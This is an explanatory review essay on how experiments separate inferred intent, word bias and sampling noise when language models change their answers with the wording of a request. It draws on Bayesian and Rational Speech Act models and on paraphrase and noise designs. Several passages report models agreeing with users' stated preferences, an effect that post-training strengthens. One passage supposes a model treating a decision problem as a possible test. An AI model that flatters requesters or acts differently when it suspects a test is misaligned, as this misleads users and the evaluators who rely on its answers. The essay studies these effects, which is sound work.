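# How Experiments Separate Inferred Intent from Noise When Language Models Respond to Wording

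## Why the same facts in different words can produce different answers

Many people now ask assistants built on large language models for advice, and the advice depends partly on how they word the request. For example, someone with $20,000 in savings might ask whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup. One version of the message says the investment has a 60% chance of turning out well, and another says it has a 40% chance of not turning out well. The two statements are equivalent, yet an assistant may answer "uncertain" to the first and "no" to the second.

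Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 decisions of this kind, each at four levels of probability, and asked for a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the hopeful wording to "no" under the gloomy one.

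Psychologists call each wording of the same facts a frame, and a systematic difference in responses between frames a framing effect. They have argued for decades about what framing effects show about human rationality. Most of that argument also applies to models, with the complication that a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Inference, bias and chance

One possible explanation for a changed answer is intent inference, in which the model infers from the wording what the requester (the person it takes to have written the prompt) believes, values or wants done. Somebody who mentions the 40% chance of failure may have doubts about the friend, or may want permission to say no. A human financial adviser would probably pick up on that, and it would be rational to do so.

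Another possibility is a systematic bias toward certain words, which moves the answer regardless of what those words imply about the requester. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found a pattern that looks more like this bias than like inference. Parikh gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a tag question ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The tag makes the user's preferred answer fairly obvious, yet it lowered agreement by 7 points on average. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. For GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell 28 points with the tag and rose 48 with the plain statement. Both wordings are evidence of the same preference, so a model responding to that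 preference should have moved the same way both times.

A settled decision may not seem worth contradicting, so Parikh also tested an open one ("I'm leaning toward Luna"). Of the 17 tag-resistant models in that test, 15 still agreed at least as often as they did with the neutral question. The models therefore seem to react to the grammatical construction, though Parikh acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish a learned reaction to the tag from a judgment that happens to coincide with it.

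The remaining possible cause is sampling noise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt, run twice, can produce two different answers. How much this matters varies a lot between tasks. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms ("Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?"). Answers to the two frames pointed to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, while two answers to the *same* positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. The wording had a real effect of about four percentage points, but much of the 28% disagreement between frames was due to chance.

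Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in a follow-up with three models, where wording changed answers more than noise did. Repeated answers to one frame disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers across frames disagreed in 34.3%. Some of the contrast between the studies may come from settings, since Zhang and colleagues turned the models' randomness down to its minimum and Yun and colleagues left it at the default. Still, noise cannot account for most of the shift in the investment advice. The results don't show whether the models inferred something from the requester's choice of words or just reacted to the words.

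### The two main kinds of frame

Experiments on people mostly use either attribute frames or risky-choice frames, and the difference turns out to matter a great deal.

In attribute framing, people judge one thing on one dimension, which the experimenter describes in either positive or negative terms. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of an experimental treatment for a rare disease. Some participants read that 85% of patients survive at least five years, while others read that 15% die within five years. The first group rates the treatment more highly. People also rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Researchers have found this pattern in many settings and call it the valence-consistent shift, meaning that a positive description produces a more positive evaluation.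 The investment question has roughly the same structure, with one option and one probability that can be stated in two ways.

In studies of risky-choice framing, people choose between a safe option and a gamble. The standard example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak will kill 600 people unless something is done. In the gain frame, the safe program saves 200 people, and the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss frame, 400 people die under the safe program, and the gamble has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The programs are the same in both frames, and the safe program and the gamble save the same number of people on average. People lean toward the safe program when they read about lives saved and toward the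 gamble when they read about deaths.

This result replicates. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the disease problem on a six-point scale where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the gamble. The average was 2.85 in the gain frame and 3.84 in the loss frame, and the gap was nearly the same in a later wave of the survey.

Models can show it too, sometimes in exaggerated form. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used the disease problem and three variants of it about money, equipment and wildfire. Given only the short description, every model chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and all had to answer without reasoning first. That may matter, because in a comparison of 20 models by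 Ge and colleagues (2026), cited by Chandramouli and Gernand, conversational models were sensitive to the frame and models that reason before answering were not.

For a long time, most researchers took both kinds of framing effect as evidence of irrationality. They relied on description invariance, the principle that redescribing the same options in equivalent words should not change anyone's choice. If one program is better by your own standards and the wording tells you nothing new, then choosing it under one frame and rejecting it under the other means you chose wrongly at least once. Tversky and Kahneman therefore concluded in 1986 that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", because a theory of how people actually choose has to include framing effects, which a theory of how they ought to choose has to forbid.

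### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

That argument's weak point is its assumption that the wording tells the listener nothing new. Craig McKenzie and J. D. Nelson challenged this assumption in 2003, and *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) developed their challenge by distinguishing two meanings of "equivalent".

Two frames, such as "85% survive" and "15% die", are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. This stricter condition depends on how people talk, so logic alone cannot establish it. If speakers tend to say "15% die" in different circumstances than "85% survive", a listener can learn about the circumstances from the phrase. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

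It is tempting to reply that nothing can follow from "15% die" that does not also follow from "85% survive", since anyone can deduce the one from the other. In a later chapter, Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, agree, and then explain why it doesn't help. An experimenter cannot plant a bare fact in someone's head. What the participant actually learns is that *a speaker said* "85% survive", and this is a different event from a speaker saying "15% die". Listeners may draw different conclusions from different events. (How far those conclusions should go is a matter for a formal model of the listener, which comes later.)

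The simplest tests of whether speakers choose their frames in a patterned way used cups of water. McKenzie and Nelson showed that people are more likely to call a cup with water at the halfway mark "half empty" if it was previously full than if it was previously empty. Listeners seem to know this. Participants told only that someone had described a glass as "half empty" tended to infer that it had started out full. "Half full" was a weaker clue that the glass had started out empty, which makes sense because speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the more unusual description.

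To test whether people draw such inferences without a questionnaire prompting them, Sher and McKenzie sat participants at a table with two clear plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. "Just to get things started", the experimenter asked each participant to pour water from one cup into the other and then to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Both cups now held the same amount, so either one fit the request. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. The result also held for quarters and three-quarters, and follow-up questions showed that the participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

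Speakers also tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected when they describe things other than water. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the outcome. When exactly three rolls came up black, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

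The research-team experiment shows that a speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. Duchon and colleagues (1989) had found an ordinary attribute framing effect: participants playing supervisors gave a research and development team a bigger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie used the same situation to study how speakers choose their words. Their participants read about either a brilliant team, whose members led their fields and whose failures were valiant, or a hopeless team with the same success rate. Participants then described the team to a supervisor by filling in sentences, one of which made them choose between reporting successes and failures. They were much more likely to report successes for the brilliant team than for the hopeless one.

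A supervisor who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker admires the team, so it is sensible to give the team a bigger budget. Sher and McKenzie describe the positive frame as an implicit recommendation.

None of this shows that inference causes listeners' judgments to shift. The traditional explanation, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarize it, is that "lean" has nicer associations than "fat". That would be the human counterpart of a model's bias toward certain words. But there is decent evidence that inference causes at least part of the shift. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) found that the inferences people draw from a frame were enough to produce a "framing effect" in other people who never saw a one-sided description.

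### A fact, an attitude or a wish

Wording can reveal at least three different things. It can reveal a fact about the object, as when "half empty" suggests that the cup used to be full. It can reveal the speaker's attitude, as in the research-team experiment. It can also reveal what the requester wants done, which was partly the case in the pouring experiment, where participants had to work out which of two equally filled cups would satisfy the experimenter's instruction.

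A speaker's knowledge, attitude and goal often go together, but they don't have to. A doctor who mentions a treatment's mortality rate may know that the rate is unusually high, may dislike the treatment, or may want the patient to refuse it. A doctor can also dislike a treatment and still want the patient to take it because the alternatives are worse.

Someone making her own decision usually needs the facts. The speaker's attitude is useful to her mainly as evidence about those facts, and she may not need to consider what the speaker wants. An assistant, however, acts for the requester, so it most needs to understand what the requester wants done, and the request is often its only evidence. It would therefore do its job badly if it ignored everything but the literal content of its instructions.

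"What the requester wants" can mean the answer they hope to hear or the result they hope to get. The would-be investor may hope to hear a yes and also want to keep the savings. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark that tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, treats following a user's implied stance as a failure, because it leaves people with advice "tainted by how they happened to phrase a question". That seems right where the facts settle the answer. It is much less clear for cat names, where agreeing with someone who has already picked one does little harm.

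Developers also seem to train this responsiveness into models, whether or not they mean to. Parikh ran the same decisions on four openly published training pipelines, and in all four, agreement with a stated preference rose during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. So when a model's answer follows the wording of a request, one plausible explanation is that the model is guessing what the requester wants.

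### The disease problem is harder to explain away

Proponents of information leakage do not claim that it excuses framing effects in general. Sher and McKenzie wrote in their chapter that "we do not know" whether leakage matters in risky-choice framing, and McKenzie and colleagues still said in 2025 that its relevance there is not well established.

A leakage explanation works only if whatever leads speakers to choose a frame is also a good reason for listeners to respond as they do. The research team example meets this condition, because admiration leads speakers to mention successes, and a team that people admire deserves more money. In the disease problem, however, the safe program and the gamble both get the same frame, and nobody has shown that hearing about both in terms of lives saved is a reason to prefer the safe one.

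Sher and McKenzie found hints that the way people describe the safe program reveals which program they prefer. They asked participants to choose between the two programs, fully described, and then to describe them to a committee in terms they chose themselves. Of those who preferred the safe program, 81% described that program by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But nearly everyone described the gamble in mixed terms, with a chance that 600 would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, which isn't the wording the standard experiment uses.

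Researchers have also defended the human response in other ways. Anton Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the usual wording gives only half of the safe option's outcome, and the framing effect went away when participants read that 200 people would be saved *and* 400 would not. Other researchers think that people interpret "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this reading fully explains the effect, since risky-choice effects also appear in gambles for money, where "at least" is not a plausible interpretation. They put more weight on incomplete preferences, since someone whose values do not rank the two programs can pick either one without making an error.

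Zhang and colleagues got a result like Kühberger's with language models. When they rewrote the prompts to state both probabilities, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of the noise. This looks like a good practical fix, but it does little to explain why the original wording changed the answers, because a two-sided description removes both the one-sided word that might trigger a bias and the requester's choice of that word, which might reveal what they think.

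### From changed answers to claims about goals

A model whose choices change with the wording may still have settled aims. The title of *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of how models respond to moral dilemmas when the proposal contains a negation, leans toward the view that such a model has no settled aims, or has aims that the wording changes. The paper argues that logic fixes how answers to the positive and negative versions should relate, so any departure must come from how the model handles the negation. This is a good argument against blaming stray differences between prompts, but it does not rule out that the model took the negation as a sign of what the requester believed or wanted to hear.

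An adviser whose goal is always to protect a client's savings may give more cautious advice when the client sounds worried, because the adviser's beliefs about the client have changed. A model that answers "no" to the gloomy version of the investment question might be making a similar inference, or it might be reacting to the word "not", and the answer alone doesn't show which. Inference is a weaker explanation for different answers to the disease problem, since there is no established account of what the gain or loss wording tells the reader. Even there, a large gap could come from a habitual response to words like "die" and "lost", which would be a defect in how the model reads the question rather than a change in what it is trying to achieve.

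## What a rational reader should infer from a choice of words

An adviser who hears worry in a client's wording has some reason to be more cautious. How much more depends on how often worried people use that wording. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, quantifies this.

### From a frame to a belief

A college basketball recruiter is reading a scout's report on a high-school player. The player made 40% of his shots last season, so the scout can report either that he made 40% or that he missed 60%. Leong and colleagues used this scenario in their experiments, but the rest of the example is invented. The recruiter doesn't know whether 40% is a good or a poor record in the local league. On a ten-point scale, a good player would be worth 7 to the team and a poor one 4.

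Before reading the report, the recruiter thinks a good player and a poor one equally likely, so the *prior* probability of "good" is 0.5. The recruiter also knows something about how scouts write. Say that they use "made" for 70% of good players and 30% of poor ones, and otherwise use "missed". These probabilities of a word given the facts are the *likelihoods*. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give the *posterior*, which is the probability that the player is good given the word the scout chose:

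$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{"made"}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7$$

The same calculation for "missed" gives 0.3. The player's expected worth is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1 points after "made" and 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9 points after "missed". A perfectly rational recruiter shows a framing effect of 1.2 points, even though both reports give the same shooting record.

The direction of this effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Sher and McKenzie consider any background condition C that matters to the decision. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C holds than when it doesn't, then C is more probable after "A" than after "B". In the odds form of Bayes' rule, hearing "A" multiplies the odds of C by P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C), which is greater than 1. If the speaker must say one or the other, "B" is less likely when C holds, so hearing "B" multiplies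 the odds by less than 1.

The size of the effect depends on the prior. A recruiter who starts 90% sure that the player is good ends up at 95% after "made" and 79% after "missed", and the framing effect shrinks to 0.48 points. People who already know a subject should therefore react less to the frame. In Leong and colleagues' second experiment, people who knew basketball well did show a smaller framing effect for shooting records, although self-reported knowledge had made no significant difference in the first.

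The likelihoods are claims about how people talk, and nobody can work them out from the meanings of the words. In a study of stereotypes, Holmes and colleagues wrote two sets of questions that correspond closely to the two sides of Bayes' rule. One set asked which of two sentences a journalist with a given stereotype would write (the likelihood), and the other asked which stereotype the writer of a given sentence seemed to hold (the posterior). Answers to the two sets were consistent enough that the researchers treated them as measuring one ability.

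### Why the speaker said this and not something else

The example used assumed figures of 0.7 and 0.3. The Rational Speech Act framework derives such figures from the speaker's goals. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the basic version of the framework as three layers of reasoning.

At the bottom is a *literal listener*, who hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is false. Above that is a *speaker*, who favors utterances that would lead the literal listener to the truth:

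$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\text{literal}}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying it, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker sticks to the best option. At the top is a *pragmatic listener*, who applies Bayes' rule to this speaker, just as the recruiter did to the scout:

$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \times P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)$$

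Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has to pick one out with a single word and says "blue". A literal listener would give the two blue objects equal probability. A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. "Circle" identifies the circle for certain, so with $\alpha$ at 1 and equal costs, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" and "square" equally often, because each word fits two objects. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

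This basic version fails to predict any framing effect between logically equivalent frames. "Made 40%" and "missed 60%" are true in exactly the same states, so both leave the literal listener with the same beliefs, and the logarithm in the speaker's formula is the same for both. Their costs might differ, but that difference doesn't depend on whether the player is any good. The speaker therefore picks "made" equally often for good and poor players, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing from the choice.

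Information leakage therefore requires a speaker who is doing something besides identifying the true state. Scontras and colleagues review several extensions that model such speakers, including one in which the listener also infers which question the speaker means to answer. Someone who says they paid a million dollars for a coffee is probably answering the question of how they feel about the price, so the listener concludes that the coffee was rather expensive and the speaker is annoyed. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) instead models a speaker who wants to persuade. A listener who expects persuasion can take a weak argument as a bad sign, because a speaker with a stronger one would have used it. In the paper's experiment, only participants who expected speakers to be persuasive reliably reacted this way.

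The speaker's formula needs only a small extension to cover the scout. Suppose "made" gets a bonus when the scout thinks well of the player, and "missed" gets the same bonus when the scout doesn't. If $\alpha$ times the bonus is about 0.85, the scout uses the matching word 70% of the time, as in the example. Doubling $\alpha$ raises this to about 84% and the rational framing effect to about 2.1 points. As $\alpha$ falls toward zero, the choice of words becomes random and the effect disappears. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same limit for a teacher choosing examples.

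Language models seem able to make inferences of this general type. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, had three models rate a person who says a bicycle cost "500 dollars" or "about 500 dollars", either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is casually considering buying one. All three matched the direction of all ten effects in an earlier study of people, including the greater penalty for vagueness with the insurance agent, but they often got the sizes wrong. But "500" and "about 500" differ in literal meaning, so this isn't evidence that models make such inferences from logically equivalent frames.

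### When chance picks the words

If the recruiter learns that the scout flipped a coin to choose between "made" and "missed", each word has a probability of 0.5 whether the player is good or poor. The posterior probability that the player is good therefore stays at 0.5. The player's expected worth is 5.5 points under either frame, so the rational framing effect is zero.

More generally, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) point out in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that the likelihood in Bayes' rule depends on how somebody selected the data. Even infants appear to be sensitive to this. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants were surprised when a blindfolded person drew an improbable set of balls from a bin, but much less surprised when the person could see into the bin and might have been choosing.

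Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, tested adults on a made-up word such as "wug". Participants saw three very similar objects labeled as wugs. Either a teacher had picked the examples, or the participants had started from one and guessed the other two. Participants tended to give the word a narrower meaning when the teacher had chosen, even though the final display was the same. The effect was significant in only two of the five experiments. The pooled estimate, which included the original studies, was about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the original estimate for adults. So people do consider how examples were chosen, though less than the early results suggested.

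What matters for the listener is how they *believe* the speaker selected the words. McKenzie and colleagues note that an ordinary framing experiment assigns frames to participants at random, which makes the frames uninformative. Participants don't usually know this, and they may reasonably respond as though somebody had chosen the words. An experimenter can therefore change what a frame implies without changing the frame, by adding a random-wording disclosure, which is a statement that chance and not the requester selected the wording. (A later section covers experiments that do this.)

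Suppose the recruiter is only 80% sure that the disclosure is true. The probability of "made" is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 for a good player and 0.46 for a poor one. The expected worth is 5.62 points after "made" and 5.38 after "missed", so the framing effect is 0.24 points. This is 20% of the original 1.2, the same as the probability the recruiter gives to the scout having chosen the word.

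The proportion is exact only because these scouts use "made" half the time overall, so neither word is evidence of whether there really was a coin. Suppose instead that scouts write "made" for 90% of good players and 70% of poor ones. A scout choosing freely would then write "missed" fairly rarely, so a recruiter who reads it becomes 91% confident that there was a coin. The effect is 0.94 points under free choice and falls to 0.12 after the disclosure, whereas the simple 20% rule would have predicted 0.19.

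### Separating inference from the pull of a word

These calculations suggest a way to measure inference. Let $E_{\text{chosen}}$ be the framing effect when the reader thinks the speaker chose the words, and $E_{\text{chance}}$ the effect when the reader thinks chance did, with each one averaged over enough answers to smooth out sampling noise. The key quantity is the difference between them:

$$D = E_{\text{chosen}} - E_{\text{chance}}$$

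For a rational recruiter who fully believes the disclosure, $D$ is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 points. The raw effect $E_{\text{chosen}}$ is also 1.2, but only because this recruiter has no bias toward either word. Real readers may well have such a bias. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) treats framing as a possibly non-Bayesian influence, in which language can affect people without serving as evidence about the world.

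Suppose the pleasant sound of "made" adds 0.5 points to the framing effect however the word was chosen. The raw effect rises to 1.7, which overstates the inference, but the effect under chance wording rises to 0.5, so the difference $D$ is still 1.2. If the bias were −1.2 points instead, it would cancel the inference and the raw effect would be zero. An experimenter who measured only the raw effect would conclude that the wording didn't matter. But the effect under chance wording would be −1.2, so $D$ would still be 1.2.

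The framing effect that remains when wording is chosen by chance is an estimate of residual sensitivity, which is the effect left after a design has accounted for intent inference and sampling noise. Some of it may not be bias toward a word, because a reader might take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" even if a coin flip had picked the sentence.

The subtraction assumes that the bias is equally strong in both conditions, and a disclosure could easily break this by drawing attention to the wording. If the recruiter corrects for the sound of "made" after hearing about the coin, and the bias drops from 0.5 to 0.2, then $D$ comes out as 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5 and overstates the inference. If the disclosure instead makes the reader more cautious by the same amount under both frames, the shift cancels out. The subtraction also assumes that the answers can still change in the direction being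 tested. A model that already says yes in 98% of runs can hardly say it more often under the hopeful frame, whatever it has inferred.

Belief is probably the harder assumption to satisfy with language models. The reader has to believe the disclosure when it appears, and believe that a real person chose the words when it doesn't. A model might treat any tidy decision problem as a possible test. If it assigns a 30% probability to random wording without a disclosure and 80% with one, the two effects in the original example are 0.84 and 0.24, so $D$ is only half of its proper value. If the model ignores the disclosure entirely, $D$ is zero, the same result a pure bias toward the word would produce. A large positive $D$ is therefore much more informative than a small one, unless the experimenter has an independent check that the model registered the disclosure.

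### A fixed goal with changing beliefs

An assistant has to choose an action as well as form a belief. Researchers model this as an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot both work toward the human's objective, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, an AI assistant helps a person build a structure in a Minecraft-based game without knowing in advance what the structure is.

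The wording of a request is one of the human actions that such an assistant can learn from. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers a probability distribution over the person's goals and then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Put in terms of value instead of cost, the assistant picks the action $a$ that maximizes

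$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid u)\, U(a, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is what the requester wants, $u$ is the wording, and $U(a, \theta)$ is how well the action serves a requester who wants $\theta$. The assistant's goal is the function $U$, which doesn't depend on the wording. Only the belief $P(\theta \mid u)$ does.

Take the person from the previous section who asks whether to put savings into a friend's startup. Suppose that requesters are either keen to invest or wary of losing their savings, with equal probability. Keen ones mention the 60% chance of success with probability 0.7, and wary ones with probability 0.3. Otherwise they mention the 40% chance of failure. The assistant's belief that the requester is keen is then 0.7 after the hopeful wording and 0.3 after the gloomy one. With some invented values for each piece of advice, the calculation goes like this:

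| Advice | Value if keen | Value if wary | Expected value, hopeful wording | Expected value, gloomy wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Uncertain | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |

The assistant answers "uncertain" to the hopeful version and "no" to the gloomy one, although its goal stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that this was also the most common change in real models. The example shows that an assistant with a fixed goal can produce this pattern, but the match is not evidence that the real models were making inferences, because the values in the table could have been different.

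*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines an assistant's policy as a mapping from the human's action to the assistant's action. Under this definition, the assistant's answers can vary with the requests it receives while its policy stays the same.

The model assumes that the assistant acts on what it believes, but real language models sometimes don't. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six language models tasks such as choosing among online listings, while another model, sometimes instructed to mislead them, gave advice. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. But when the researchers asked the six models to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, every model's average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for helpful advice. So a language model could infer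 a lot about the requester from a frame and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it.

### A changing goal can give the same answers

Another agent might learn nothing about the requester from the wording. It always puts the chance that the requester is keen at 0.5, but the wording changes how much it cares about each possibility. After the hopeful wording, it multiplies the "value if keen" column by 1.4 and the "value if wary" column by 0.6. After the gloomy wording, it swaps the two multipliers. The expected value of "yes" under the hopeful wording is then 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−1) = 0.4, as before. The other entries in the last two columns also stay the same, so the agent gives the same answers.

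This isn't a quirk of the chosen numbers. For any assistant with a fixed goal and changing beliefs, define a new value function that depends on the wording:

$$U_u(a, \theta) = \frac{P(\theta \mid u)}{P(\theta)}\, U(a, \theta)$$

An agent that keeps its prior belief $P(\theta)$ and maximizes $U_u$ will always choose the same action as the original assistant, because the prior cancels out of the sum. An experimenter who records only the answer to each frame therefore cannot distinguish a changed belief from a changed goal, no matter how many pairs of prompts they test.

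Lewis and Frank describe a similar difficulty in psychology. Children who hear an unfamiliar word tend to pick the unfamiliar object, and two explanations predict this choice. The children might assume that each object has only one name, or they might wonder why the experimenter would use a strange word for a familiar thing.

If the answers shift by about as much as people's speaking habits would justify, that is some reason to prefer the fixed-goal account. The multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 work only because they match how often keen and wary people use each phrase, and it would be a strange coincidence if an agent's values tracked those frequencies. But this argument rests on plausibility, and it needs good data on how people talk.

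A more direct test changes the belief and keeps the words the same. If a coin flip picked the wording and the fixed-goal assistant believes this, its estimate of the chance that the requester is keen stays at 0.5. "Uncertain" is then worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so the assistant answers "uncertain" to both versions. The other agent, whose values are set by the wording itself, still switches from "uncertain" to "no", but so would a model with a stable goal and a habit of reacting to the word "not".

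## Repeated sampling, counterbalanced frames and questions with a known answer

The coin-flip test compares two framing effects, so its result is only as reliable as the measurement of each one. The first step in measuring them is to estimate sampling noise, which an experimenter can do by running identical prompts many times.

### Where the variation comes from

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote 10 versions of the prompt and ran each one 100 times per model. Differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. The choice of prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, so anyone who ran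 each prompt once could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of the prompt. Setting a model's randomness to zero reduces this noise but doesn't make the answers fully repeatable, partly because of how the hardware handles parallel computation.

Run-to-run noise matters in ordinary benchmarks too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

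In a framing experiment, answers can also vary with the exact paraphrase and with the order of the options. If all these influences simply add up, the variance of a single answer is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{frame}} + \sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}} + \sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$$

Fuller versions add terms for combinations, such as an order effect that is stronger under one frame. The paraphrases also have to be genuine, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the same task, content and answer format.

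In an invented example, an assistant scores the startup investment from 0 to 100. The experimenter runs one hopeful prompt and one gloomy prompt 50 times each, listing "invest" before "keep the savings" in half of the runs and after it in the rest. The average score is 58 for the hopeful prompt and 52 for the gloomy one. Repeated answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of the 6-point gap is 2, and the framing effect looks highly significant.

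The experimenter then writes four more paraphrases of each frame and runs those 50 times as well:

| Frame | Average score for each paraphrase | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 58, 49, 55, 51, 57 | 54 |
| Gloomy | 52, 56, 48, 57, 52 | 53 |

The gap is now 1 point, while paraphrases of the same frame differ by as much as 9 points, so the original result came from an unlucky choice of sentences.

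The variance formula shows what went wrong. Sampling contributes 100 to the variance of a single answer. The paraphrase averages have a variance of 14, but 2 of that is leftover sampling noise (100 divided by 50 runs), so paraphrase contributes about 12. If listing "invest" first adds 6 points, order contributes 9. The frame contributes nothing detectable. Sampling is therefore 83% of the total, but it is also the easiest part to average away. With $P$ paraphrases per frame and $R$ runs of each, and with order balanced so that it cancels, the variance of the gap between frames is

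$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{P R}\right)$$

With one paraphrase and 50 runs, the standard error is 5.3 points, although variation between runs alone would give only 2. Increasing the runs to 5,000 lowers it only to 4.9, whereas using five paraphrases with 50 runs each lowers it to 2.4. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, explains that a particular prompt has the same effect on a particular model in every run, so extra runs can't average it out.

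*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a paraphrase baseline with real models. The researchers asked three small open models to make moral, medical, legal and interpersonal decisions, and took the majority answer over repeated samples. Rewriting a scenario to stress particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while ordinary paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. Describing an option more vividly changed 9% to 17% of decisions. Without the baseline, this would have looked like a framing effect, but it was no larger than the effect of paraphrasing the options.

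The value-laden rewrites have a clearly larger effect than the baseline, but some of them change the meaning as well as the wording. One replaces "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate", which is not logically equivalent.

Noise always raises the rate of changed answers, so it also helps to look at the direction of the changes. Noise alone should move answers both ways about equally. Of the 2,153 changes that Zhang and colleagues found in advice about investments and similar decisions, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the hopeful frame to "no" under the gloomy one, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes were therefore toward more cautious advice, which chance can't explain. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced their templates with conversational paraphrases, though the rate of change fell from 36.8% to 34.2%.

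### Rephrased instructions to model judges

Paraphrases can matter a great deal when models grade other models' work. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, with five versions of each judging prompt. For example, one version reads "Is the response understandable?" and another uses the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". The study had 825 experimental conditions.

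The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With randomness near its minimum, repeated runs of the same prompt scored 0.89. Different versions of a prompt scored 0.40 on average across tasks and models, though the paper's text also gives 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. Judges were more consistent on concrete questions, such as whether the evidence supports an answer (0.69), than on the quality of open-ended responses (0.28).

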